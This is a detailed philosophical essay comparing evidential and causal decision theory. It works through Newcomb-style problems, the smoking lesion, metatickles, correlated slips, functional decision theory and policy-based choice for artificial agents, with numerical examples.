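| Open white | $1,000,000 | $1 | $0 |
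| Open neither | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |

If the agent decides to open the black box, she expects to find a million dollars in the white one. If she decides to open the white box, she expects to find $1,000 in the black one. If she decides to open neither, she expects both to be empty and is content with her cent. Opening neither is therefore the only ratifiable option, although opening either box would almost certainly bring her at least a dollar. This case makes it hard to maintain that an agent must choose a ratifiable option whenever one exists.

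Schwarz suggests that the list of options may be at fault. If options are states of mind that end deliberation, as Hedden's decisions are, it is natural to include states of indecision, in which the agent rules out some acts and leaves others open. For example, she might be inclined towards the white box with a probability of about 0.999 and towards the black box with a probability of about 0.001. If the predictor's forecast follows the same odds, opening either box is worth about $999, so this state is ratifiable and far better than one cent. It would also be a ratifiable option in the case with only two boxes.

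Schwarz takes this as a further reason to treat options as states of decision and indecision instead of overt acts, though he is not entirely convinced. Someone might punish the agent for being undecided, just as someone might charge her for tossing a coin, or she might dislike being undecided.

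## Adding the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires

Jeffrey revised evidential decision theory by having the agent suppose that she has decided. Ellery Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that no revision was necessary. His agent still compares acts by their news value, but first she takes into account what she knows about her own beliefs and desires. If a lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, then once an agent knows how much she wants a cigarette, smoking it is no further evidence that she has the lesion.

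### From tickles to metatickles

The simplest version of this argument relies on a feeling. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines an agent in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in her little finger if the million is in the opaque box and no tickle if it isn't. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so taking both boxes has a news value $1,000 higher than taking one. In the smoking case, the tickle is an urge to smoke. Vassend places this urge on the causal path from the gene to smoking, so holding it fixed removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, just as holding the gene fixed would.

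A hidden cause need not produce any feeling, however. Eells therefore replaced the tickle with a metatickle, R, which is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking "the best act". He also assumed that she believes this and knows what her beliefs and desires are. If C is the hidden cause and affects her choice only through R, then

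P(C | choose A & R) = P(C | choose not-A & R).

In other words, R screens off her choice from C. If she also does whatever she chooses, the news value of an act A, given R, is

V(A | R) = Σ P(K | A & R) × U(K & A) = Σ P(K | R) × U(K & A),

where K stands for the states of the world that she cannot influence. The last expression is A's causal expected utility, calculated with the probabilities she has after learning R. Evidential and causal decision theory then give her the same advice.

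In case one of the lesion example, the lesion acts on the choice and, according to EDT, the agent should abstain. We can add a craving to this case without changing the original figures. Suppose that the lesion influences choices only by causing a craving, and that 90 per cent of people with the craving and 10 per cent of those without it choose to smoke. Among 10,000 people, 2,000 have the lesion, and 1,750 of these have the craving. Of the 8,000 without the lesion, 1,000 have the craving. As before, 3,200 people smoke and half of them have the lesion.

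Someone who notices the craving knows that she is one of the 2,750 people with it, of whom 1,750 have the lesion. Of the 2,475 who smoke, 1,575 have the lesion, and of the 275 who abstain, 175 have it. The share is about 64 per cent in both cases. If a cigarette is worth 10 with or without the craving, the news values are as follows.

| What she knows | Lesion, given smoking | Lesion, given abstaining | V of smoking | V of abstaining |
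|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her craving | 0.5 | 0.059 | −40 | −5.9 |
| She has the craving | 0.636 | 0.636 | −53.6 | −63.6 |
| She has no craving | 0.034 | 0.034 | 6.6 | −3.4 |

She should now smoke whether or not she has the craving. Having the craving is bad news, but she learns of it before she chooses and cannot avoid that news by abstaining.

The calculation requires that people with the same R sometimes choose differently. If everyone with the craving smoked, nobody could say how common the lesion was among people who had the craving and abstained. Eells's equation likewise makes sense only if the agent, knowing R, still gives each choice some probability.

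The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies on the agent's beliefs and desires and she knows them as well as the predictor does. She should then take both boxes. An evidentialist who thinks that taking one box is right therefore has no reason to use Eells's defence.

### Agents who do not know their own minds

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter objected that an agent may not know R. They criticised the tickle defence in a 1983 paper and added a postscript on metatickles when it was reprinted in 1985, in a volume that also included a reply by Eells. Lewis raised a similar objection. He accepted that a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also advise partly rational people, including those who "cannot quite tell the strengths" of their beliefs and desires before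 they act.

Self-knowledge may have to be very accurate for the defence to work. Suppose the agent in case one judges whether she has the craving and is right 80 per cent of the time, while her choice depends on the craving itself. If she judges that she has it, the lesion has a probability of about 0.60 given that she smokes and 0.12 given that she abstains. The gap is slightly wider than when she knew nothing about her craving, so EDT still recommends abstaining. It also does so if she judges that she has no craving. With these figures, she must be right more than 99 per cent of the time before EDT recommends smoking on either judgement.

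This is because her choice is further evidence about the craving. If she thinks she has a craving but finds it easy to abstain, she was probably mistaken and is less likely to have the lesion. Abstaining remains good news until she is almost certain of R.

Eells accepted that it is "desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents" (quoted by Sobel). He also argued that causal decision theory needs metatickles, because without them it may recommend an option that is not ratifiable, as in the problem he devised with Harper. But this argument doesn't help much in the lesion case, where causal decision theory still recommends smoking even if the agent knows nothing about her craving.

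Huttegger answers Lewis by comparing the best versions of the two theories. Causal decision theory is also demanding, since an agent has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which ordinary people may fail to do. He also cites Stalnaker's remark that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. An agent might therefore take R into account without being able to describe it. This makes Eells's assumption less strange, but the agent's unconscious beliefs about her craving would still have to be accurate.

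An agent with an explicit list of preferences would avoid this difficulty. Benya_Fallenstein points out on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that an AI system that knew its own utility function would know whether it valued "smoking" and could update on that fact.

### Problems that survive self-knowledge

Sobel argues that even perfect self-knowledge would not always bring EDT into line with causal decision theory. Once R has made acts independent of states, an act that is better in every state, such as taking both boxes, has the higher news value however probable each state is. In the popcorn problem neither act is better in every state, so the advice depends on how confident the agent is, at the end of her deliberation, that there is popcorn.

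The filmgoer thinks popcorn is very unlikely, but she believes that she will go only if the hidden signal prompts her. Going therefore has a news value of 9.8, and staying has a news value of −0.02. In the version of Eells's theory that Sobel discusses, she recalculates repeatedly, taking her own inclinations into account. Since going looks better, she becomes more confident that she will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the time going is no longer evidence about popcorn, she is almost certain that there is some. Going still looks better, at 9.8 against −1.98, although she has learned nothing about the vendor's stock.

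Eells defended his theory in a 1989 reply. One possible defence is that Sobel's filmgoer should take account of R before she recalculates. If the signal can influence her only by changing her beliefs and desires, and she knows that she still thinks popcorn very unlikely, her choice should not raise the probability of popcorn above 0.01. Going is then worth −9.8 and staying −0.02, so she should stay. But she expects the signal to work on her unconsciously. If it could make her go without first changing her beliefs and desires, knowing R would not remove the connection between going and popcorn.

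In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action Newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991), Sobel maintains that ideal evidentialists and causalists would still act differently in some problems of this kind. They would also hope for different things in problems that involve other people's acts or no act at all. A mother, for example, might hope that her son doesn't smoke, because his smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Knowing her own beliefs and desires would not help her, because the relevant R describes her son's. Sobel considers this important if a theory of rational choice should fit with a theory of what it is rational to want to be true.

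Skyrms gives an example in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree however much the agent reflects. A Nice Demon has predicted which of two acts she will perform. If the prediction is correct, she receives 1 for Act 1 or 2 for Act 2. She is certain that it is correct, so Act 1 has a news value of 1 and Act 2 has a news value of 2, and evidential decision theory recommends Act 2. She is also 90 per cent confident that the demon predicted Act 1, so the acts' causal expected utilities are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and causal decision theory recommends Act 1.

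Reflection cannot remove the connection between act and prediction, because the agent gives a mistaken prediction a probability of zero. If she expected to raise that probability later, a bettor could exploit her. He could get from her, for free, a bet that wins a dollar if the demon is wrong, since she would consider it worthless at the start, and then sell it back to her at a profit once she had changed her mind. Skyrms uses the example to show that no coherent and continuous model of deliberation makes evidential and causal values agree in every problem. The example doesn't show that EDT gives bad advice, since she is certain to get 2 if she performs Act 2.

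### From choices to acts

So far we have assumed that people do what they choose. But Eells's argument is about how a hidden cause influences a choice. He needs a further premise to draw the same conclusion about the act, because once the agent has chosen, something might still influence what she does.

This happens in case two of the lesion example, where the lesion does not influence the agent's beliefs, desires or choice but overrides some choices to abstain. R therefore contains no information about the lesion. Even if she knows R perfectly, the news values of smoking and abstaining do not change, and EDT still recommends abstaining.

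Van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, but with two agents. Anna and her twin Bella must each decide whether to rat on the other or cooperate by staying silent. Each knows her own beliefs and desires, and believes that her sister's choice is highly correlated with her own but not influenced by it. If we grant Eells's argument, R screens off Anna's choice from Bella's choice and act. Anna should then rat if there are no slips, because ratting is better for her whatever Bella does.

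But either sister may accidentally do the opposite of what she has chosen, and their tendencies to slip are also correlated. Neither slip causes the other. Armendt describes the problem without numbers, so the following probabilities and payoffs are only an illustration. Anna's payoffs are

| | Bella cooperates | Bella rats |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Anna rats | 4 | 1 |

Given R, both sisters are almost certain to choose ratting. Both slip with probability 0.09, and each slips alone with probability 0.01. Neither slips in 890 of 1,000 such situations.

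Anna cooperates in 100 of the 1,000 situations, always by accident, and Bella also cooperates in 90 of these. The news value of cooperating is therefore 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Anna rats in the other 900. Bella rats in 890 of these and cooperates by accident in 10, so the news value of ratting is (890 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 900, or about 1.03. An evidentialist who conditions on the act and R therefore tells Anna to cooperate.

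If Anna instead considers her choices, she has to include her slips in the value of each. Bella will almost certainly choose to rat either way.

| What happens | Probability | Payoff if Anna chooses to cooperate | Payoff if Anna chooses to rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slips | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
| Both slip | 0.09 | 4 | 3 |
| Only Anna slips | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Bella slips | 0.01 | 3 | 4 |
| Expected payoff | | 0.4 | 1.2 |

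Anna should therefore choose to rat. Causal decision theory gives the same result. In that theory, the probability that Bella cooperates is 0.1 whatever Anna does, so ratting is worth 1.3 and cooperating 0.3.

Cooperating looked attractive because Anna would probably be doing it by accident, and her accidents tend to coincide with Bella's. But if Anna chose to cooperate and did so, it wouldn't be an accident, and Bella would probably rat on her. The case of closing one's eyes had the same fault.

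Van Fraassen's example also persuaded Jeffrey that his ratifiability rule could fail. Given that Anna has decided to rat, cooperating is worth 2.7 and ratting about 1.03, so ratting is not ratifiable under Jeffrey's version. Even with her decision held fixed, her act is still evidence about Bella.

Sobel doubts that such correlated slips are plausible. A stroke might prevent Anna from ratting after she had finally decided to, but there is no reason to expect Bella to have a stroke at the same moment. He still thinks a possible case is enough to refute the rule. A jailer could make correlated slips more plausible by giving both sisters a drug that sometimes makes people say the opposite of what they intended.

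Crossed wires would help the objector less than the drug does. If the sisters answered by pressing buttons and the jailer had miswired both sets, Anna could press "rat" and the machine would record "cooperate". An evidentialist could then treat pressing the button as the act, since Anna controls that. The drug is harder to deal with because it affects her between her choice and her first bodily movement.

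### Symmetric fallibility

Armendt asks what an evidentialist would have to assume about slips in order to extend Eells's conclusion from choices to acts. His suggestion is a condition called symmetric fallibility. For a hidden state C,

P(A & choose not-A & R & C) = P(not-A & choose A & R & C),

and the same holds if C is false. In the smoking case this means that, among people with the lesion and a given R, as many slip into smoking after choosing to abstain as slip into abstaining after choosing to smoke. The numbers must also balance among people without the lesion.

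A count shows why this is enough. The number of people with the lesion who smoke is the number who chose to smoke, minus those who slipped out of smoking, plus those who slipped into it. If the slips balance, the number who smoke equals the number who chose to smoke. The same holds for people without the lesion, so the lesion is exactly as common among smokers as among those who chose to smoke. It is also exactly as common among abstainers as among those who chose to abstain. So if R screens off the choice from the lesion, it screens off the act too. In case two the slips do not balance, because 60 people with the lesion slip into smoking and none slip out.

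Symmetric fallibility is stronger than an evidentialist needs. Suppose Anna is certain to choose ratting and slips at random one time in ten, without any connection to Bella. She slips out of ratting but never into it, which violates the condition, yet her act is still no evidence about Bella. Armendt also gives a weaker condition, which the evidentialist cannot do without if R screens off the choice:

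P(A & choose not-A | C & R) − P(not-A & choose A | C & R) = P(A | R) − P(choose A | R).

The left-hand side is the net rate at which slips lead people into A when C holds. C doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the net rate must be the same whether C is true or false. With random slips, Anna's net rate into ratting is −0.1 whether Bella rats or cooperates. In van Fraassen's problem, it is about −0.01 when Bella rats and −0.9 when Bella cooperates.

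Whether slips balance can depend on how confident the agent is about her own choice. Suppose Anna thinks she is equally likely to choose ratting or cooperating, while Bella is still certain to choose ratting and the slip probabilities are as before. In 1,000 situations, Anna cooperates 500 times and rats 500 times, and Bella cooperates in 50 of each, so symmetric fallibility holds. Ratting now has a news value of 1.3 and cooperating 0.3, the same as their causal values.

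As Anna becomes more confident that she will choose ratting, cooperating becomes stronger evidence of an accident. If she assigns a probability below about 0.15 to choosing cooperation, cooperating has the higher news value. Above that, ratting does. This makes evidential decision theory hard for her to follow, because expecting to choose either act tends to make the other look better.

### Whether the theory should apply to such cases

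In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) accept that the defence needs an assumption about slips. Eells had earlier assumed that the effects of a common cause are independent of each other given that cause. The joint paper drops this assumption and defends EDT by appeal to rational deliberation instead of the nature of causes. They require the agent to believe that slips are random with respect to the outcome, whichever option she chooses. This condition is better than exact balance because purely accidental slips satisfy it even if they all go in one direction.

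They justify it by asking when decision theory is useful. If Anna believed that something would make her act match Bella's whatever she decided, deliberation would be useless, because it would not influence what she did. They conclude that an agent who thinks a problem suitable for rational decision should not believe that her act will follow the correlation regardless of her choice.

Most correlated slips, however, leave the agent some control. According to Armendt, Eells and Sober respond to these cases by treating the suitability of decision theory as a matter of degree. The more closely slips follow the outcome, the worse EDT performs, but the less suitable the problem is for any theory of rational choice. On this view, EDT's failures do not count against it.

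Armendt doubts that suitability comes in such degrees. If Anna's choice makes any difference to what she does, she has reason to choose well. Even if suitability does come in degrees, EDT still gives bad advice in problems that are suitable to a considerable degree. In the illustration, Anna rats nine times out of ten when she chooses to rat and one time in ten when she chooses to cooperate. It would be odd to tell her that rational choice had little relevance to her situation.

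EDT's failure isn't proportional to Anna's loss of control either. Suppose each sister slips once in 100 situations, and half of Anna's slips coincide with Bella's. In 1,000 situations, they both slip in 5, Anna slips alone in 5 and Bella slips alone in 5. Given that Anna cooperates, Bella cooperates half the time, so cooperating has a news value of 1.5, compared with about 1.02 for ratting. EDT still favours cooperating, even though Anna does what she chooses 99 per cent of the time.

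Choosing to cooperate would now be worth 0.04 and choosing to rat 1.02, a difference of 0.98. When slips were ten times as common, the difference was 0.8. Bad advice harms Anna more when she has more control, because she is more likely to carry it out.

Eells and Sober could point out that the advice goes wrong in this version only if Anna is more than 99.5 per cent sure that she will choose to rat. Someone who is still deliberating may not be that sure. But she approaches certainty as she makes up her mind, and Eells's agent is supposed to learn from watching herself decide. Armendt observes that such an agent would have to go on believing that her slips are harmless after everything she learned while deliberating.

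### Conditioning on the choice as well as on R

Anna's difficulty disappears if she evaluates her choices, since R already screens these off from what Bella does. This requires no assumption about slips. The evidentialist also has a reason to evaluate choices that is independent of Newcomb's problem, so the change isn't merely a device for getting the causalist's answer. As with Hedden's hiker at the creek, considering only the act leaves out the ways the choice can go wrong.

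Conditioning on the choice without R would not be enough. If Anna knows only that the sisters tend to choose alike, her choosing to cooperate is strong evidence that Bella has chosen to cooperate. If their choices always match and the slips are as in the first illustration, choosing to cooperate is worth 0.89 × 3 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.8 and choosing to rat is worth 1.2, so she should choose to cooperate.

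R deals with causes that influence the choice, and conditioning on the choice instead of the act deals with causes that operate after the choice. The table shows what EDT advises with each combination.

| Problem | Act | Act and R | Choice | Choice and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, case one | Abstain | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Lesion, case two | Abstain | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Van Fraassen's twins | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Rat |

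The last column agrees with causal decision theory in every row. But an evidentialist who adopts the approach in that column gives up Eells's original aim of keeping the act as the option.

R and the choice itself may not capture every influence on the choice. Armendt challenges the premise that a rational agent knows that her choices result only from her beliefs, desires and deliberation. He imagines an agent who believes that space aliens influence a random 1 per cent of her choices in ways that do not wholly depend on her beliefs and desires. She may be perfectly reasonable in the other 99 per cent, but she cannot tell before choosing which kind of decision she is facing.

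We can adapt this to Newcomb's problem by letting the aliens fill the opaque box. Suppose an agent with a given R faces 10,000 such problems and the aliens intervene in 100. In 50 of these they put in the million and make her choose one box, and in 50 they leave the box empty and make her choose both. In the remaining 9,900 the opaque box is empty, and she chooses both boxes 9,850 times and one box 50 times. She gets the million in half of the 100 cases where she chooses one box, so that choice has a news value of $500,000. Choosing both has a news value of $1,000.

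EDT therefore favours one box even when the agent conditions on both her choice and R. The aliens seldom intervene, but choosing one box is so unusual for her that it is strong evidence that they have. Accidental cooperation was informative in van Fraassen's problem for the same reason. Causal decision theory instead uses the overall probability of the million, 0.005, so it values one box at $5,000 and both at $6,000.

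Huttegger would say that this agent does not act with "integrity", meaning that her choice doesn't depend only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. In his own model of deliberation, EDT can still disagree with causal decision theory when the agent believes that hidden factors influence her choices. He thinks such an agent is in an uncomfortable position under either theory, since a causalist who takes both boxes may also doubt that her reasons determined her choice. But the causalist's advice is the same whether or not that doubt is resolved. To arrive at the same advice, the evidentialist would have to find out whether the aliens had intervened this time, and neither her choice nor R contains that information.

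## The option as the output of a program or as a policy

Armendt's space aliens can interfere with an agent's choice, but if the agent is a computer program, they cannot alter what the program returns for a given input. Similarly, a fault in a calculator can change the total it displays, but not the fact that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Some researchers who study artificial agents therefore hold that an option is an output of the agent's decision procedure, rather than a movement or a mental event. Others hold that it is a policy, a rule that specifies what the agent does for every input it might receive.

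This changes the advice in the example with the aliens. Suppose they override whatever the agent's procedure returns in one problem in 100. If the procedure returns "one box", she can expect $5,005, nearly all of it from the cases where the aliens fill the box and make her take it. If it returns "both boxes", she can expect $5,995. She should therefore take both boxes, although choosing one box had a news value of $500,000 when she conditioned on the choice itself.

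### The cosmic ray

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If the agent conditions on taking the best action, it infers that the rays have damaged it and that it should pay to have itself reset, so the best action looks worse than the poor one.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes an agent that can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then needs a check-up that costs $1,000.

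Suppose the agent is a robot whose program always returns "$1", and a ray hits it in one problem out of 1,000. The robot takes $100 when the ray hits and $1 otherwise. If it takes $100, a ray has certainly hit it, so taking $100 has a news value of 100 − 1,000 = −900. Taking $1 has a news value of 1, so EDT recommends taking $1, which is what the robot expected to do.

If the robot's program always returned "$100", the robot would take $1 only when a ray hit it. Taking $1 would then be worth −999 and taking $100 would be worth 100, so EDT would recommend $100. A robot that is certain of either output will therefore choose it, which confirms its expectation. With these figures, EDT recommends $100 only if the robot thinks there is more than about a 0.9 per cent chance that its program returns "$100".

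Now suppose the robot conditions on what its program returns. If the program returns "$100", the robot gets $100 with probability 0.999, and otherwise gets $1 and pays for the check-up. The value is 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (1 − 1,000), or about 98.9. If the program returns "$1", the value is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (100 − 1,000), or about 0.1.

| What the robot conditions on | V of $1 | V of $100 |
|---|---|---|
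| Act, if it is sure its program returns "$1" | 1 | −900 |
| Act, if it is sure its program returns "$100" | −999 | 100 |
| Output, if it is unsure what its program returns | 0.1 | 98.9 |

Conditioning on a decision would give the same result as conditioning on the output if the ray always hit after the robot had decided. But a ray could also hit the processor during the calculation and change the decision. A decision to take $100 would then be as strong a sign of damage as the physical movement. The ray would not change what the program, considered as a mathematical function, returns for this input.

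### Certainty about one's own program

Conditioning on the output has its own drawback. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. If the agent has an accurate enough description of that world, it gives probability zero to every action except the one it will take, so it cannot give the others a news value.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT, the agent ignores actions with probability zero. An agent that is certain that it will take $1 therefore takes $1, even if $100 is available and no cosmic rays exist. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that extreme expectations can make an evidentialist do anything.

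One remedy is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory because of cases like the cosmic ray, where the robot has a positive probability of taking $100 only because a ray might have damaged it.

Conditioning on the output makes this worry more serious. The ray can make the robot take $100 even if its program returns "$1", but it cannot change what the program returns. A robot that is certain that its program returns "$1" can therefore calculate a misleading value for taking $100, but it cannot calculate any value for returning "$100". Only a robot that does not yet know what its program returns can calculate the 98.9 in the table.

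Even a robot that can read its own code can have this ignorance, because it may have to run the program to find out what it returns. But standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, including truths about what a program returns for a given input. An evidentialist who treats outputs as options therefore needs probabilities that allow for ignorance of mathematics as well as of the world.

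### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid conditioning altogether. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. If x is what she has observed and U is her utility, the quantities that the three theories compare are

EDT: E(U | x, act = a)

CDT: E(U | x, do(act = a))

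FDT: E(U | do(f(x) = a)).

Here E means expected value, f is the agent's own decision function, and "do" again marks an intervention from outside. In CDT the intervention sets a physical act, while in FDT it sets the function's output, which also changes everything that depends on that output, including other people's calculations of it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two calculators that add the same numbers on opposite sides of the universe, although neither influences the other.

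In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has worked out what the agent's function returns. If the agent supposes that it returns "one box", she also expects the predictor to have foreseen this. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, this output is worth $990,000 and "both boxes" is worth $11,000, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, nobody is calculating her function. The probability that she has the lesion is the same whichever output she supposes, so she smokes.

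EDT gives the same figures as FDT in Newcomb's problem, which makes FDT look like EDT with a new kind of option. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some of their allies hope for a version of FDT in which the agent conditions on f(x) = a. They don't adopt it because they know of no definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false mathematical statement. An intervention doesn't require the output to have a positive probability, so an agent who is certain that her function returns "one box" can still consider what would happen if it returned "both boxes".

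They also object that conditioning keeps correlations that have no relevant mechanism behind them. Conditioning on outputs instead of acts would not remove all of these. Suppose the robots whose programs return "$100" all come from one factory, which fits no shielding, so cosmic rays hit half of them. Conditional on returning "$100", the robot expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−999), or about −450. Returning "$1" would be better news. Under FDT the output has no effect on the shielding, so the robot should return "$100" as long as it thinks the chance of a ray is below one half.

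FDT needs a diagram showing what depends on what, including the mathematical dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot say how an agent should work out these dependencies from experience, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. FDT's advice depends heavily on the diagram. If a predictor simulates the agent's reasoning, the prediction depends on her decision function and she should take one box. If the predictor only checks for a gene that is common among one-boxers, the connection is like the one between smoking and the lesion, and she should take both boxes. An evidentialist who thinks the two methods are equally reliable doesn't need a view on which one the predictor used.

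### The next action or the whole policy

An agent that acts many times has to consider how to respond to each thing it might observe. Soares and Fallenstein show why this matters with a case of blackmail. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal, may send it a message demanding $100 million. She sends it if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this.

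When the message arrives, paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying. But suppose the agent compares policies before any message arrives. A policy of paying loses $100 million in 99.6 per cent of cases and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. A policy of refusing loses $150 million in 0.4 per cent of cases, an average of $0.6 million, so the agent should adopt the policy of refusing.

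Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found two ways to extend EDT to a series of actions. Write h for everything that has happened so far, a for the next action, e for what the agent observes after it and u(e) for the utility of that observation. If the agent conditions only on its next action, a policy π has the value

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

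If it conditions on its whole policy, the value is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where π stands for the statement that its later actions will be the ones the policy prescribes. Each sum runs over the possible observations, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy afterwards. The policy must also be time-consistent, which means that at every point it prescribes the action that looks best at that point.

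Because of this last requirement, conditioning on a policy does not commit the agent to following it. Everitt and colleagues let the agent in Newcomb's problem look into the opaque box before choosing. The policy of looking and then taking one box whatever it sees is worth $990,000 if the agent conditions on the whole policy. But once the agent sees the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the policy is not time-consistent. Both versions of EDT recommend not looking. Both would also pay the blackmailer once the message had arrived, because h then includes the message. To refuse, the agent must choose its policy at the start and keep to it. Abram Demski calls this way of choosing "updateless" in the online essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman*.

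The two versions of EDT disagree in an example where a parasite infects half of all agents. The parasite makes infected agents fond of cats and later makes them ill, which is worth −10 to them. An agent can pay a doctor 4 to remove any infection. An agent who doesn't see the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Infected agents meet a kitten with probability 0.2, and healthy agents always meet one. Among agents who meet a kitten, 80 per cent of those who are infected pet it, compared with 20 per cent of those who are healthy.

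Of 1,000 agents who stay away from the doctor, 500 are infected. Of these, 400 fall ill without meeting a kitten, 80 pet one and 20 meet one but leave it alone. The 500 healthy agents all meet a kitten, and 100 pet it while 400 leave it alone. An agent who meets a kitten and leaves it alone therefore has a 20 in 420 chance of being infected. Leaving it alone has a value of about −0.48 and petting it has a value of about −3.44, so EDT recommends leaving it alone.

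If the agent conditions only on its next action, staying away from the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48), or about −4.3. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so it should go. If it conditions on its whole policy, it leaves out the 180 agents who pet the kitten. Everitt and colleagues also give the 400 agents who fall ill at once a second action, which has no effect. Only half of them take the one the policy prescribes, so the other 200 are left out too. This leaves 620 agents, of whom 220 are infected, so staying away is worth about −3.5 and the agent should not see the doctor.

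Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent takes leaving kittens alone as a sign of good health. But the result depends on the second action that has no effect. Without it, all 400 agents who fell ill at once would remain in the calculation, staying away would be worth about −5.1, and both versions would recommend seeing the doctor.

Their explanation better fits a calculation that includes every agent that would leave a kitten alone if it met one, even if it never meets one. If the same percentages apply, 100 infected agents and 400 healthy ones have this disposition, and staying away is worth −2. The agent should therefore condition on its disposition, not on the actions it will actually perform. A disposition is closer to a function in FDT's sense, because it includes responses to inputs that the agent never receives.

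Causal decision theory has only one version here. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on later actions gives the agent no further evidence about what it will observe next. A causal agent therefore gets the same result whether it intervenes on its next action or on its whole policy, and it sees the doctor either way.

### When everyone uses the same procedure

If all the agents in the parasite example followed EDT, all of them would leave the kitten alone, infected or not, so the figures of 80 and 20 per cent could not describe them. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection to the smoking lesion problem, since smoking and the lesion are not correlated in a population of evidentialists who all abstain. For the stated correlation to hold, the agent would have to live among people who use a different decision procedure, and be unaware of this and of her own desires. They recommend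 that philosophers abandon the problem.

The objection changes the advice in case one of the lesion example, where the lesion acts on the choice. Suppose the utilities and the share of people with the lesion stay the same. Suppose also that everybody has the same beliefs and desires and follows EDT, except for rare accidents unrelated to the lesion. Then one in five smokers and one in five abstainers have the lesion. Smoking is worth −10 and abstaining −20, so EDT recommends smoking.

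Fixing the procedure removes the correlation between the lesion and the procedure's output, but not the correlation between the lesion and the physical movement. In case two, the lesion overrides some choices to abstain, so if everybody's procedure returns "abstain", only people with the lesion smoke. An evidentialist who conditions on the act therefore still abstains.

Fixing the procedure is also a problem for an evidentialist who wants to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If a robot and the predictor both know what the robot's program returns, and only faults that nobody can foresee make the robot do otherwise, this knowledge works like Eells's metatickle and EDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT recommends taking one box only if the robot is uncertain about its program or the predictor can foresee the faults.

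### Robots that cannot see their own preferences

Demski accepts that the original lesion problem is badly posed and constructs a version in which all the agents can follow EDT. A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. One type loves smoking and values it at 10, while the other values it at −1 because of the expense. Both value destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke.

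| | Destroyed | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Each robot has one module for beliefs and another for decisions. The decision module uses the robot's preferences, but the belief module cannot access them or observe the decision module at work. The robot therefore calculates with its preferences without knowing what they are. This blocks the tickle defence, because the robot has no urge it could notice. Each robot also tries every action with some tiny probability, so that none has probability zero.

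Suppose that both types smoke only in these random trials, so half of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth −50 + 10 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50, so it should smoke. But if all the smoke-lovers smoked, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be destroyed. Smoking would then be worth about −90 to a smoke-lover and abstaining nearly 0, so it should abstain.

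The robots settle between these extremes. A reader of Demski's essay calculated that smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the other robots. If 1,000 in a million ordinary robots smoke, then 1,500 in a million smoke-lovers do. The chance that a smoker is a smoke-lover is then 60 per cent, so a smoke-lover values smoking at −60 + 10 = −50, the same as abstaining. Nearly all smoke-lovers abstain, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Under causal decision theory, smoking does not change the 50 per cent chance of destruction, so all smoke-lovers smoke.

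Conditioning on the robot's actual output would not help here. The decision module takes the robot's preferences as an input, so an output of "smoke" is evidence of those preferences. Demski adds that choosing a policy at the start would not help either, because the robot already has preferences it cannot see. In the discussion below the essay, one reader suggested a policy that depends on them, such as "smoke if you love smoking". But an ordinary robot thinks it may be a smoke-lover, so it expects to lose 0.5 on average from this policy, while a smoke-lover expects to gain 5. Adopting the policy would therefore be evidence of being a smoke-lover, just as smoking is.

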